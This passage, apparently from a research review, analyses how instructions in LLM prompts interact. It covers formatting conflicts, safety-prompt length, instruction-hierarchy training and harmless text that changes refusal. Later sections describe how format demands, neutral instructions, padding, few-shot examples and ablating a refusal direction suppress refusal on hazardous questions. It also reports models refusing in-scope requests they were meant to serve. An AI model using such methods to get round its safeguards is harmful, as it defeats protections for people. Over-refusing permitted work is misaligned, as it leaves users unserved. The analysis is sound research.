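These conflicts must come from the particular pairing of instructions, because having more instructions cannot by itself produce gaps this large. On arithmetic problems, Sonnet's average pass rate fell only from 96% with one instruction to 85% with five, a drop of a few points per added instruction.

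The bullet conflict arises because a model that writes five bullets of advice and then lists its assumptions as bullets ends up with at least seven. It could follow both instructions by numbering the assumptions or by counting them among the five. The instruction to include a section headed "Alternatives" also calls for a list, and its joint pass rate with the five-bullet rule was also 0%.

The summary and confidence instructions probably interfere because both lines naturally go at the end of an answer. The summary has to come last, so a reply that ends with its confidence level breaks the summary rule. Putting the confidence line first would satisfy both instructions.

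JSON and a short title are less clearly compatible in any useful sense, because the opening bracket that technically satisfies the title rule isn't a title. An operator would probably consider this pair impossible, and if so, the model's failure isn't evidence of interference.

Most of these conflicts are over one feature of the text, such as the number of bullets or the last line. They still count as interactions, because a model that follows each instruction perfectly on its own fails when given both. But a careful reader could predict many of them from the wording, and clarifying the instructions might remove them. It's harder to say what they imply for combining a safety rule with a persona, since those don't compete for a countable feature.

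The same kind of clash can happen with only one formatting instruction. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added trivia questions, arithmetic problems and other tasks to prompts with a formatting rule. In one example, o4-mini had to suggest three dog names in exactly three bullets and then solve an arithmetic problem. It wrote the three bullets correctly, then used four more for the arithmetic. Mittal examined 187 cases in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that task. In 51 of them, the model kept the format for the original task and dropped it for the added one. In another 44, it produced the required ending but then kept writing.

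### How reliable the pair counts are

Every rate in the list of Sonnet's ten strongest conflicts is a multiple of 5%. Rates such as 5% and 95% need at least 20 responses, so Anand and Chattaraj probably collected 20 for each pair and 20 for each instruction alone. Twenty responses are enough to detect a fall from 100% to 0%. But a true rate of 50% measured on 20 responses has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the test would miss many moderate interactions. For example, it could easily fail to detect that a persona lowered compliance with a dose rule from 90% to 75%.

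The synergies deserve less confidence than the strongest conflicts. Two instructions that each succeed 100% of the time alone cannot show a synergy, because their joint pass rate cannot go higher. An instruction that often fails alone has more room to improve. For example, Sonnet followed the "Alternatives" section only 75% of the time by itself. Each instruction belongs to 21 pairs, so two or three such instructions could account for all 42 of Sonnet's synergies.

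Chance can have the same effect. If an instruction happened to do badly in its 20 solo responses, its baseline is too low, and all 21 of its pairs look better than they are. Correcting for multiple tests does not by itself remove an error that all 21 comparisons share.

Anand and Chattaraj report a conflict rate of about 12% among satisfiable pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. The estimate lies outside the interval, so at least one of the figures is wrong or they describe different counts. Sonnet's 26 conflicts among 216 pairs are 12%, and the usual interval for that count would be about 8% to 16%. The printed interval fits 17 or 18 conflicts, which is about 8% of pairs, and may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis. Even a corrected interval would be too narrow if it treated the pairs as independent, since many share an instruction.

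The number of conflicts also doesn't explain which model collapses most. GPT-5-mini had the lowest pass rate with 20 instructions but the fewest conflicts. Anand and Chattaraj conclude that the accumulation of instructions, rather than denser conflicts, drives its collapse. This reading is reasonable, and it undercuts their more general claim that pairwise conflicts drive the decline. GPT-5-mini's 23 conflicts could still matter more than Sonnet's 26 if they were stronger, but accumulation is the simpler explanation.

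The pairs that conflict also differ considerably between models. The rank correlations between the models' 231 interaction scores are 0.23, 0.27 and 0.28. These are statistically significant, but they include the impossible pairs, which should score badly in any model. If those 15 pairs had the 15 lowest scores in two models and the other 216 scores were unrelated, the rank correlation would still be about 0.18. Much of the correlation could therefore come from the impossible pairs rather than from similar behavior, although the noise from using 20 responses also pushes the correlations down. An operator who switches models should test the pairs again.

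### Why uncorrelated failures can hide a conflict

Suppose a model follows each of two instructions 95% of the time when it receives only one. When it receives both, it follows each 70% of the time and both together 49% of the time. Since 70% × 70% is 49%, the failures are independent and Vasileva's coefficient, φ, is zero. But the baseline from single tests is 95% × 95%, or about 90%, so Anand and Chattaraj's measure shows a conflict of about 41 points.

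To see where the difference comes from, let $a$ and $b$ be the pass rates alone, $a'$ and $b'$ the pass rates when both instructions are present, and $j$ the joint pass rate. Then

$$j - ab = (j - a'b') + (a'b' - ab).$$

Anand and Chattaraj measure the whole gap on the left. The first bracket on the right, which φ measures after rescaling, is zero in the example. The second bracket measures how much each instruction's presence harms the other, and it accounts for all 41 points.

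The most consistent conflicts can leave φ undefined. If Sonnet always writes the "Assumptions" section and always breaks the five-bullet rule as a result, neither outcome varies. A correlation needs variation in both, so φ can't be calculated even though Sonnet never follows both instructions. If the model followed exactly one of the two instructions each time, but not always the same one, φ would be −1.

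Vasileva calculated φ only from prompts with at least four instructions, because any one pair rarely appears in prompts with fewer. She calls this conservative, reasoning that instructions that don't interfere with each other in a prompt with many instructions are unlikely to do so in a prompt with fewer. But φ cannot detect how much having many instructions has already lowered the pass rates.

She also treats a negative φ as a sign of synergy. Because only one pair falls below −0.05, she concludes that no choice of instructions would help. But a negative φ means that one instruction tends to fail when the other succeeds, which is closer to a conflict. To find instructions that are easier together, she would have to compare each instruction's pass rate with and without the other.

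Anand and Chattaraj's measure has the opposite weakness, because the second bracket combines general load with interference between the two instructions. However, each instruction is paired with 21 others, so their data would allow the replacement test that separates load from interference.

### Screened and unscreened sets

The two studies also used different combinations. Anand and Chattaraj tested every pair, including pairs of instructions that can't both be followed. Vasileva's rules exclude combinations of a valid-JSON instruction with any of 12 others. Her final list of 36 instructions has no general JSON instruction, only one that asks for a puzzle solution in JSON and one that asks for a scene description in JSON. Her experiment therefore mostly lacks the largest source of conflict in Anand and Chattaraj's, the general JSON instruction.

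Her screening also rejects prompts in which two instructions require different numbers of sentences, and it removes many of the conflicts that arise when instructions require different values of the same feature. If two instructions require the same value, as an exact sentence count and an acrostic of the same length do, their results are positively correlated.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much it matters to screen instructions for conflicts. The IBM researchers attached ten instructions to each of 538 queries, choosing details such as word counts and keywords so that the instructions didn't contradict each other. Without those checks, the average conflict score at ten instructions was 18% higher. For a single pair, an increase of that size would raise the share of responses that broke at least one of the two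 instructions from about 23% to 27%.

That difference is modest, but the comparison understates the effect of screening because Elder and colleagues had already replaced three kinds of instruction that were too hard to combine with others, including all-capitals and all-lowercase text.

### A conflict score without a baseline

The score itself is a poor measure of conflict. For each pair $(i, j)$ in a set of $k$ instructions, Elder and colleagues sample responses to a prompt containing only those two, and $c_{ij}$ records how often the model breaks at least one. The score for the set is

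$$\text{conflict score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}.$$

The sum has $k(k-1)$ terms, so dividing by $k$ leaves $k-1$ times the average failure rate of a pair. The score therefore rises with $k$ even if no pair gets harder. These are the published scores for Llama 3.3 70B, with that growth removed in the last column.

| Instructions in the set | Average conflict score | Score divided by k − 1 |
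|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.23 |

The score rises with list length because longer lists contain more pairs. The average pair is no more likely to fail in a list of ten than in a list of two. Elder and colleagues nevertheless take the rising score as partial evidence that longer lists contain more inherent conflict and so are harder to follow.

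Even the constant 23% could arise without any conflict between instructions. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of instructions in prompts with two, so if failures were independent, it would break at least one instruction in 23% of those prompts (1 − 0.88²). Determining whether the second instruction made the first harder to follow requires pass rates for each instruction alone, which the score does not use.

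The score predicted the average pass rate after the model revised its answers, with a correlation of −0.79 for two instructions and −0.37 for ten. A strong correlation is almost guaranteed for two instructions, because the score is then a second measurement of the same pair on the same query. Hard instructions also raise the score and lower the pass rate whether or not they conflict. An operator could therefore use the score to find difficult prompts, but not to learn which instruction is interfering with another.

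### Two more tests of suspected conflicts

Mittal chose four pairs of instructions that seemed likely to conflict and compared them with random pairs. Each of three models gave 60 responses per pair, spread over six combinations of added arithmetic problems and reminders. Only one pair, a word limit with an exact number of bullets, did worse than random pairs in every model. Its joint pass rate was 22 points lower for o4-mini, 17 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15 for Llama 3.3 70B. A postscript combined with quotation marks around the whole reply did slightly or much better than random pairs, although Mittal had treated those two as a hard conflict and kept them apart in the main experiment.

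Random pairs are a weak baseline, because word limits and bullet counts may be harder than the average instruction. A rough correction is to multiply the pass rates of these two instructions across Mittal's stacks of one to five. This predicts joint pass rates of 72% for o4-mini, 65% for DeepSeek and 93% for Llama, compared with observed rates of about 71%, 58% and 80%. After this correction, o4-mini shows no sign of conflict and Llama shows the most. The correction probably understates conflict, because pass rates from stacks of up to five are already lower than those for each instruction alone.

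Correlations can also exaggerate a conflict. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 20 instructions for writing marketing emails, memos and similar texts, and interpreted negative correlations between instructions as conflicts. For Qwen3 8B, they report a correlation of −0.53 between replying in JSON and placing a marker at the start of the text. Yet the model followed the JSON instruction 99.6% of the time and the marker instruction practically always, so the supposed conflict barely reduced compliance.

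A conflict between a target readability score and a list of required keywords is more plausible, and it appears in nearly all the models tested. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation is −0.28, and the overall pass rates for the two instructions are 81% and 89%. If this is an ordinary correlation between passes, it would make the joint pass rate only about 3 points lower than if the passes were independent.

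### What rewriting the prompt recovers

Anand and Chattaraj also tried to repair their instruction stacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each stack once, grouping related instructions, merging overlapping ones and stating which took precedence. The model under test then received the rewritten stack for every request.

The average pass rate rose by up to 11 points for the weakest model, and the gains for Gemini and GPT-5-mini were statistically significant. These gains are small compared with the 50 to 75 points the two models lose when the number of instructions rises from one to 20. Sonnet itself did not improve. It did slightly worse on the rewritten list with 20 instructions, but across all stack sizes the difference could be due to chance. Lengthening or reordering the original list did not produce the same gains, so the rewriting itself seems to have helped.

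In a further test of nine models, those that did worst with the original list gained the most from the rewrite, with a rank correlation of −0.85. Part of this pattern comes from calculating the gain as the new score minus the old one, which makes a model whose old score was low by chance appear to gain more. Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge this circularity. The test also used a single random seed.

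A simple reminder had a smaller effect in a comparable setting. When Mittal added a closing sentence telling models to follow all the formatting instructions, the joint pass rate for stacks of one to five instructions rose by an average of 2 to 6 points, though it fell in some conditions. Mittal's tests of a single instruction showed much larger gains, but these are harder to interpret because the version with the reminder also dropped the original writing task.

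The rewriting probably reduced load more than it resolved conflicts. GPT-5-mini benefited although it had the fewest conflicts, while Sonnet, with 26 conflicts among satisfiable pairs, did not benefit. The rewritten prompts never dropped an instruction, so they couldn't fix the 15 impossible pairs. Stating which instruction takes precedence lets a model choose which one to drop, but for a satisfiable pair it needs an explanation of how to follow both. For the bullet conflict, one extra sentence could say that the assumptions count toward the five bullets. Anand and Chattaraj did not compare their rewriting with a prompt written by a skilled person, who might have added such a sentence.

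## Adding rules to a prompt that already contains safety rules

The experiments so far mostly used instructions about format or wording. An operator also needs to know whether safety rules show the same decline and whether more safety text makes a model safer. It often helps, but the gains are uneven, and sometimes the added text makes the model less safe. Most of the evidence is about total effects, meaning the change in behavior after someone adds text. None of the experiments that lengthened a safety prompt or trained a model to rank its instructions measured an interaction between two safety rules.

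### Eight paragraphs, one at a time

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep to the job an operator gives them. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one that schedules medical appointments. Each prompt sets out the assistant's role, what it may do, what it must refuse, how to word a refusal, and examples. The assistants received in-scope requests, out-of-scope exam questions, and the same questions disguised as in-scope requests.

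In one experiment, Lei and colleagues split the system prompts into eight paragraphs, added them in order, and measured the percentage of plain out-of-scope requests that each model refused.

| Paragraphs in the prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 20 | 20 | 33 | 73 | 85 | 81 | 71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95 |
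| Mistral 24B | 89 | 97 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 15B | 44 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 77 | 87 | 83 | 84 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 | 38 | 35 | 44 | 65 | 75 | 86 | 82 |

The fifth paragraph made the largest difference for Llama, Phi-4 and Qwen3. Whether it affected Llama or Mistral more depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or odds. It raised Llama's refusal rate by 41 percentage points and Mistral's by only 1.4, but Mistral's odds of refusing rose ninefold, while Llama's rose nearly sixfold.

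The next table shows the percentages of in-scope requests accepted and disguised requests refused, with one, six and eight paragraphs.

| Model | In-scope accepted: 1 | 6 | 8 | Disguised refused: 1 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 97 | 96 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79 | 74 | 74 | 1 | 25 | 19 |
| Mistral 24B | 91 | 78 | 72 | 7 | 84 | 77 |
| Phi-4 15B | 96 | 88 | 90 | 2 | 35 | 29 |
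| Qwen3 30B | 77 | 73 | 71 | 3 | 22 | 24 |

On in-scope requests, four of the models lost 3 to 6 points and Mistral lost 19. Lei and colleagues describe this effect as marginal, which is fair for the four models but not for Mistral, whose extra safety came partly from refusing customers it was supposed to help.

The acceptance rates are also less reliable than the refusal rates. Lei and colleagues also used the full prompts in their main test, and the refusal rates there are within about one percentage point of those above. But Qwen3 accepted 85% of in-scope requests in the main test and 71% in this one. That gap is larger than the change in its acceptance rate when the prompt grew from one paragraph to eight.

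The last two paragraphs did not help most models. Llama, Gemma and Mistral refused fewer out-of-scope requests without accepting more in-scope ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. Phi-4 became more likely to answer both kinds of request, while Qwen3 became more likely to refuse both. Llama's refusal rate on plain requests fell the most, by 14 points, but the size of the drop is uncertain because Lei and colleagues give the rate at six paragraphs as 84.6% in their table and 74.6% in their text. If the text is right, the rate peaked at seven paragraphs and then fell by 10 points.

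These results suggest that prompts can become too long, but each added paragraph also changed the prompt's content and the distance between earlier rules and the user's request. If the later paragraphs contain examples of helpful answers, those examples could make a model more likely to answer, regardless of the prompt's length. Replacing the examples with neutral text of the same length would test that explanation.

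The experiment also can't reveal interactions between paragraphs. Let $r_k$ be the refusal rate with the first $k$ paragraphs. Then

$$r_8 - r_1 = (r_2 - r_1) + (r_3 - r_2) + \dots + (r_8 - r_7),$$

which holds however strongly the paragraphs interact. Each step is the effect of one paragraph when all the earlier ones are present. To find out whether the seventh paragraph weakens the fifth, Lei and colleagues would also need prompts that contain the seventh without the fifth.

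The requests were harmless. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this signals a risk of more serious failures. But a model could easily give less weight to a rule against answering physics questions than to the pharmacy assistant's rule about doses.

### One added sentence

Lei and colleagues got much larger gains by following the user's request with a single sentence that told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama refused 85% of disguised requests, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of in-scope requests. Because the added sentence came last, its position may matter as much as its content.

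However, the same sentence lowered Gemma's acceptance of in-scope requests from 74% to 37% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 97% to 57%. One possible reason is that "the text above" includes the user's question.

For Mistral, the effect of the safety reminder depended on the language of the request. The reminder raised acceptance of in-scope requests from 73% to 80% in English, but lowered it from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. The effect in Chinese was about 51 points worse than in English. The rise in English could be noise, given how much acceptance varied between tests. But even if the reminder had no effect in English, the large fall in Chinese would mean that the reminder and the language interact on every scale. An operator who tested only in English would miss this interaction.

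### Up to twenty guardrails

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between one and 20 guardrails to the system prompt of a text adventure game. They use "guardrail" to mean any rule that a reply clearly either obeys or breaks, and each one here required the model to output certain text under a certain condition. During the game, the user sent messages that triggered the guardrails one by one, and a run counted as a success only if the model obeyed all of them. The researchers ran each of five models 100 times at each number of guardrails.

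The models followed a few guardrails reasonably well, but every model's success rate approached zero as the number of guardrails grew. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did particularly well. Nothing in the test was adversarial, and the guardrails didn't conflict. Mu and colleagues collected real system prompts from two public libraries of chat assistants and found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt, so ordinary use falls at the lower end of the range tested.

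Like the curve for formatting rules, this one shows only the joint pass rate. Without the pass rate for each guardrail, it can't distinguish compounding from load or show whether particular guardrails interfere with each other.

Longer lists also meant longer conversations, because every guardrail needed its own message. The test has an option to add ordinary turns before the first trigger, which would allow a comparison between the effects of many rules and of a long conversation. The rules, which Mu and colleagues call guardrails, are also closer to formatting rules than to safety rules, since breaking one harms nobody.

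RealGuardrails, the main benchmark from Mu and colleagues, uses rules from real assistants, such as staying on topic. About half of its 239 handwritten tests add a list of banned words to an existing system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B did worse on these tests, both before and after extra training, and Mu and colleagues suggest that too many guardrails overwhelm the model's "working memory". But the list gives a reply another way to fail, so the pass rate could drop even if the model followed the original rules as well as before. Scoring the original rules separately, with and without the list, would show whether the list makes the model follow them less often.

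### Edits in a prompt-writing contest

*Non-Monotonicity and Catastrophic Risk of Prompt Interventions in Adversarial LLM Control*, a workshop paper at ICLR 2026, draws a stronger conclusion from observational data. It analyzes 29,084 matches from a contest in which 247 participants wrote prompts to attack or defend a model. Contestants lengthened a prompt more than 1,000 times. The median change in score was zero, but 11 to 17% of the expansions preceded a severe collapse, and the worst cases lost more than half of their potential score.

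Among attacking prompts, moderate expansions were associated with smaller losses and very large expansions with a sharp rise in losses. Among defending prompts, those of medium length before the edit had the worst outcomes. According to the paper, adding rules often makes prompts less safe.

The data can't establish whether adding text changes how well a defense works, because the contestants chose when to edit and what to add. Suppose a defense succeeds half the time on average, and its author expands it after a lucky run in which it succeeds 70% of the time. If the new text does nothing, the expected score afterwards is 50%, so the prompt appears to lose 20 points. An author who edits after an unlucky run would see a false gain for the same reason. Opponents can also change their prompts between matches, and a contestant who adds text may rewrite other parts at the same time.

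Attributing the collapse rate to added text would also require knowing how often unedited prompts collapse. A fair test would assign expansions at random and run the old and new versions against the same opponents. Large losses followed some of the contest's edits, which is a reason to retest a safety prompt after every addition. The contest measured changes in total score and did not measure interactions between instructions.

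### Which instruction wins a conflict

Model developers also try to make some instructions outrank others. If this worked perfectly, nothing in a user's message could weaken a safety rule in the system prompt.

Models from 2024 often failed to follow a rule in the system prompt when the user's message contradicted it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as replying only in English and only in French, with one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. The models followed an instruction 75 to 91% of the time when it was given alone. When they received both, the average rate at which each model obeyed the system prompt ranged from 10% (Qwen2.5 7B) to 46% (GPT-4o mini).

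Each instruction appeared in each position, so a model that ignored position and always followed its preferred instruction would obey the system prompt half the time. All six models averaged less than half, so either they followed the user's instruction more often or many of their replies satisfied neither. Stating in the system prompt that the model must always follow the rule raised GPT-4o's rate to 64% on short prompts. In the AAAI conference version, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) add that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than the system and user roles did.

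These results measure which of two conflicting instructions a model prioritizes, not how the instructions interact, because no reply can satisfy both and the joint pass rate has to be zero. All the conflicts were about format or wording, and Geng and colleagues note that safety rules might behave differently.

### Training models to rank instructions

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study, trained GPT-5 Mini to rank instructions by source. The system message comes first, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and the output of tools such as web search. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from source $i$, starting with the highest. The set of acceptable replies is then

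$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A lower source can narrow the choice of reply but can never bring back a reply that a higher source has ruled out.

Each training task paired a simple rule from a higher-ranked source with a message from a lower-ranked one that tried to make the model break the rule. A program checked each reply. On average across 16 tests, the share of replies that followed the higher-ranked instructions rose from 84% to 94%. The gains extended to tests unlike the training tasks, including the handwritten part of RealGuardrails (82% to 89%). Training by Mu and colleagues also raised Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate on those handwritten tests from 47% to 67%.

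When users asked for disallowed content, the trained model with a safety specification in its system prompt behaved unsafely 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original model. Helpfulness did not fall, but this depended on including tasks that penalized false refusals. Without those tasks, the average safety score rose by less than 2 points and helpfulness fell by 16.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports the other drawbacks under the heading "No capability regressions". The trained model's win rate in chat against an older model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 46% to 40%. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady.

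Guo and colleagues conclude that training makes a model respond better to safety text, which is a claim about an interaction between the two. Testing it requires unsafe-behavior rates for both the original and trained models, each with and without the specification. Their comparison omits the trained model without the specification. That model might also be safer than the original, so the drop from 6.6% to 0.7% is a total effect and does not isolate the interaction.

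They did test all four combinations for some other safeguards, such as adding an explanation of the ranking to the system prompt and repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one. Most of the safeguards helped the original model. After training they helped less, and some made the model worse at following the ranking. The smaller gains may partly reflect a ceiling, since the trained model already scored 94%. But a safeguard that helps one model and harms the other interacts with training whatever scale is used to measure the effect. Extra safety text that helps one model may therefore be useless or harmful in its successor.

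Ranking by source also does little for rules that share a source. The pharmacy assistant's dose rule, persona and format rule are all in the system prompt. If the format rule contradicted the dose rule, the formula taken literally would discard the whole system prompt. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues instead told a second model, which checked replies, to resolve such conflicts by following the later of two equally ranked instructions. An operator who put the format rule last would then lose the dose rule. The dose rule and the Max persona are compatible, so the ranking has no conflict to resolve. A model that drops the referral to a pharmacist in that case has failed in a way that this training did not target.

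## Harmless instructions and examples that change refusal

Text that has nothing to do with safety can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Adding neutral instructions, format requirements, samples of ordinary conversation or random words has changed refusal rates in at least some models. Most experiments add one thing at a time, so they measure the total effect of each addition. The few that vary a second factor suggest that the same harmless examples can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the system prompt and how its developers trained it.

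### Neutral instructions and irrelevant text

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (ICML 2026) reports that adding neutral instructions to harmful requests lowered refusal across model types and sizes. The paper describes this as a conflict between training models to follow instructions and training them to refuse harmful requests.

The fall in refusals resembles a load effect, except that refusal comes from training rather than from a rule in the prompt. The instructions themselves could cause the fall, or the extra text alone could. Replacing the instructions with the same amount of text that contains no instructions would show which.

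Very large amounts of irrelevant text have no consistent effect on refusal. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half its original level according to the results section.

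The same long padding also lowered scores on harmless versions of the tasks, from 80% to 40% for GPT-4.1-nano and to zero for Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals. A model might refuse because it has lost track of its task, so these results provide little evidence about how a few neutral instructions affect refusal.

### A demand for a single letter

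The best analysis of a harmless addition comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B refused many of them as open questions but almost none as multiple-choice questions. It also chose the correct letter about as often on questions it usually refused as on those it never refused.

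Epifantsev and colleagues tested which part of the multiple-choice prompt reduced refusals, using 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. Some prompts contained only the question and its options. Others added role text telling the model that this was a multiple-choice question, and some of these also demanded a single-letter reply.

The paper's measure of refusal stayed between 0.34 and 0.52 with role text alone. The format instruction cut it from about 0.5 to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Results were similar across three wordings, and whether the text was in the system prompt or the user's message. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern on a smaller set of questions.

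Refusal is measured by a proxy, which for Llama is the probability that the reply's first token is "I". That token opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals of the open questions and 1.7% of its other replies. Because refusals were rare, about 13% of the replies that opened with "I" were not refusals. Asking for a letter also makes "I" less likely as the first token, whether or not the model would otherwise refuse. However, most of the probability went to the correct letter, so the model was mostly answering rather than refusing with different wording.

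The experiment did not test the format demand without the role text, so it can't show whether the two interact. The demand might depend on the role text or work just as well alone.

Epifantsev and colleagues also tested the cause directly by switching off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, this lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the refusal proxy from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

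This is good evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal in Llama, but only about a tenth of the refusal that the format demand removed returned. Refusal did not return in Qwen3 8B, or when a system prompt demanded the letter, so the causal claim is supported only for Llama and only for some versions of the prompt.

### Examples that raise or lower compliance

Operators often put sample exchanges before a request so that the model will imitate them. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed harmless examples, in which the assistant answered an ordinary request, with harmful ones, in which it answered a harmful request. Each prompt ended with one of 1,404 harmful requests.

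If models learned only that the assistant complies, both kinds of example would raise compliance equally. They did not in any of the four models, though the difference in GPT-OSS 20B was small and appeared reliably only with many examples. Dai and Patel then fixed the number of harmful examples, $N_h$, at three different levels, varied the number of harmless ones, $N_b$, and fitted

$$L(p) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \ln(N_b+1),$$

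where $p$ is the probability of complying with the final request. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless examples make the model safer. The last column converts each coefficient into the effect of adding 32 harmless examples.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds of complying after 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | multiplied by 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | multiplied by 0.54 |
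| OLMo 3.1 32B, final version | −0.012 (not significant) | multiplied by 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.032 | multiplied by 1.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, early version | +0.092 | multiplied by 1.38 |

Harmless examples roughly halved the odds of harmful compliance in two models and raised them in an early version of OLMo. The effect in OLMo disappeared after preference optimization, a training stage in which a model learns from comparisons of better and worse replies. The small rise in GPT-OSS is doubtful because the calculation of its p-value (0.011) assumes that about 42,000 replies are independent, although they reuse the same 1,404 requests.

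These results show that the effect of harmless examples depends on the model. They don't show an interaction between harmless and harmful examples, because the regression has no term for one and adds their effects in log-odds. Rearranging the same 64 examples, which leaves the counts unchanged, also changed compliance by 13 to 35 percentage points in three of the models.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested each model with three harmless example exchanges added to either of two safety prompts. The role prompt describes the model as a safe assistant, and the task prompt tells it that its task is to give safe responses. The researchers combined 520 harmful requests with six known attacks and measured the share of safe replies.

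| Model | Change under the role prompt | Change under the task prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9% to 99.2% (+4.3) | 96.0% to 94.1% (−1.9) |
| Qwen 7B | 94.6% to 95.2% (+0.6) | 96.5% to 75.3% (−21.2) |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5% to 95.1% (−0.4) | 92.7% to 83.0% (−9.7) |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.8% to 99.8% (+1.0) | 93.1% to 97.8% (+4.7) |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 90.8% to 85.8% (−5.0) | 77.4% to 72.5% (−4.9) |

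Across four benchmarks tested by Wang and colleagues, adding examples led to average changes of −0.6 points under the role prompt and −3.0 under the task prompt, so the examples did more harm under the task prompt but did not help under the role prompt on average. The paper concludes that examples help role prompts and harm task prompts, citing average changes of +2.0 and −6.6 points. But the +2.0 matches the average for only the three models that improved, while the −6.6 includes all five. Averaged over all five, the change under the role prompt is +0.1.

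Pangu and Qwen 7B do show a reversal, as they do on a second benchmark, where Pangu gained 3.3 points under the role prompt and lost 3.2 under the task prompt, while Qwen 7B gained 0.9 and lost 14.2. Each safety prompt was tested in only one wording, so it's unclear whether the difference between a role and a task caused the reversal.

### Why the sign matters more than the size

The results for Qwen3 8B without reasoning show why a difference in the size of an effect between prompts is weak evidence of interaction. The examples raised its rate of safe replies by 4.7 percentage points under the task prompt but by only 1.0 under the role prompt, where the most it could gain was 1.2. Yet the odds of a safe reply rose more under the role prompt, about sixfold compared with about threefold under the task prompt.

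Pangu's results don't have this problem. Its share of safe replies rose under the role prompt and fell under the task prompt, and this reversal is an interaction whichever scale is used.

Qwen 7B's effect changes sign only if both changes are real, and its gain of 0.6 points could be noise. Even if it is, the 21-point loss under the task prompt would be hard to explain without an interaction, because both prompts started near 95% and the rate could have fallen about as far under either.

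### Refusal as a direction inside the model

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activation, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) starts from a 2024 discovery about this space, which is that a single direction controls refusal in ordinary chat models. To find it, researchers average the activations for requests the model refuses and for requests it accepts, and subtract:

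$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{accepted}}.$$

With $\hat{r}$ as the same direction scaled to length one, they can push an activation $h$ toward refusal or remove the refusal component altogether:

$$h' = h + \alpha\hat{r} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added vector, which researchers call a steering vector. Removing the component made all four reasoning models in the 2025 paper comply with more harmful requests.

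*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers have found several independent refusal directions, and that the number needed to control refusal is still unclear. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions generally raises refusal, but much more in Llama models than in Gemma models.

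Neutral instructions appear to shift this geometry. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* examined one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and derived directions for refusal, harm and instructions by subtracting averages in the same way. When neutral instructions were present, a steering vector derived from prompts without instructions was not enough to restore refusal. Vectors related to the instructions did restore it, although they were unrelated to refusal.

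A change of angle could explain the failure. Suppose that refusing and complying differ along $\hat{r}$ when there are no instructions, and along another direction $\hat{r}'$ when there are. A push of strength $\alpha$ along the old direction moves the activation along the new one by only

$$\alpha\,(\hat{r} \cdot \hat{r}') = \alpha\cos\theta,$$

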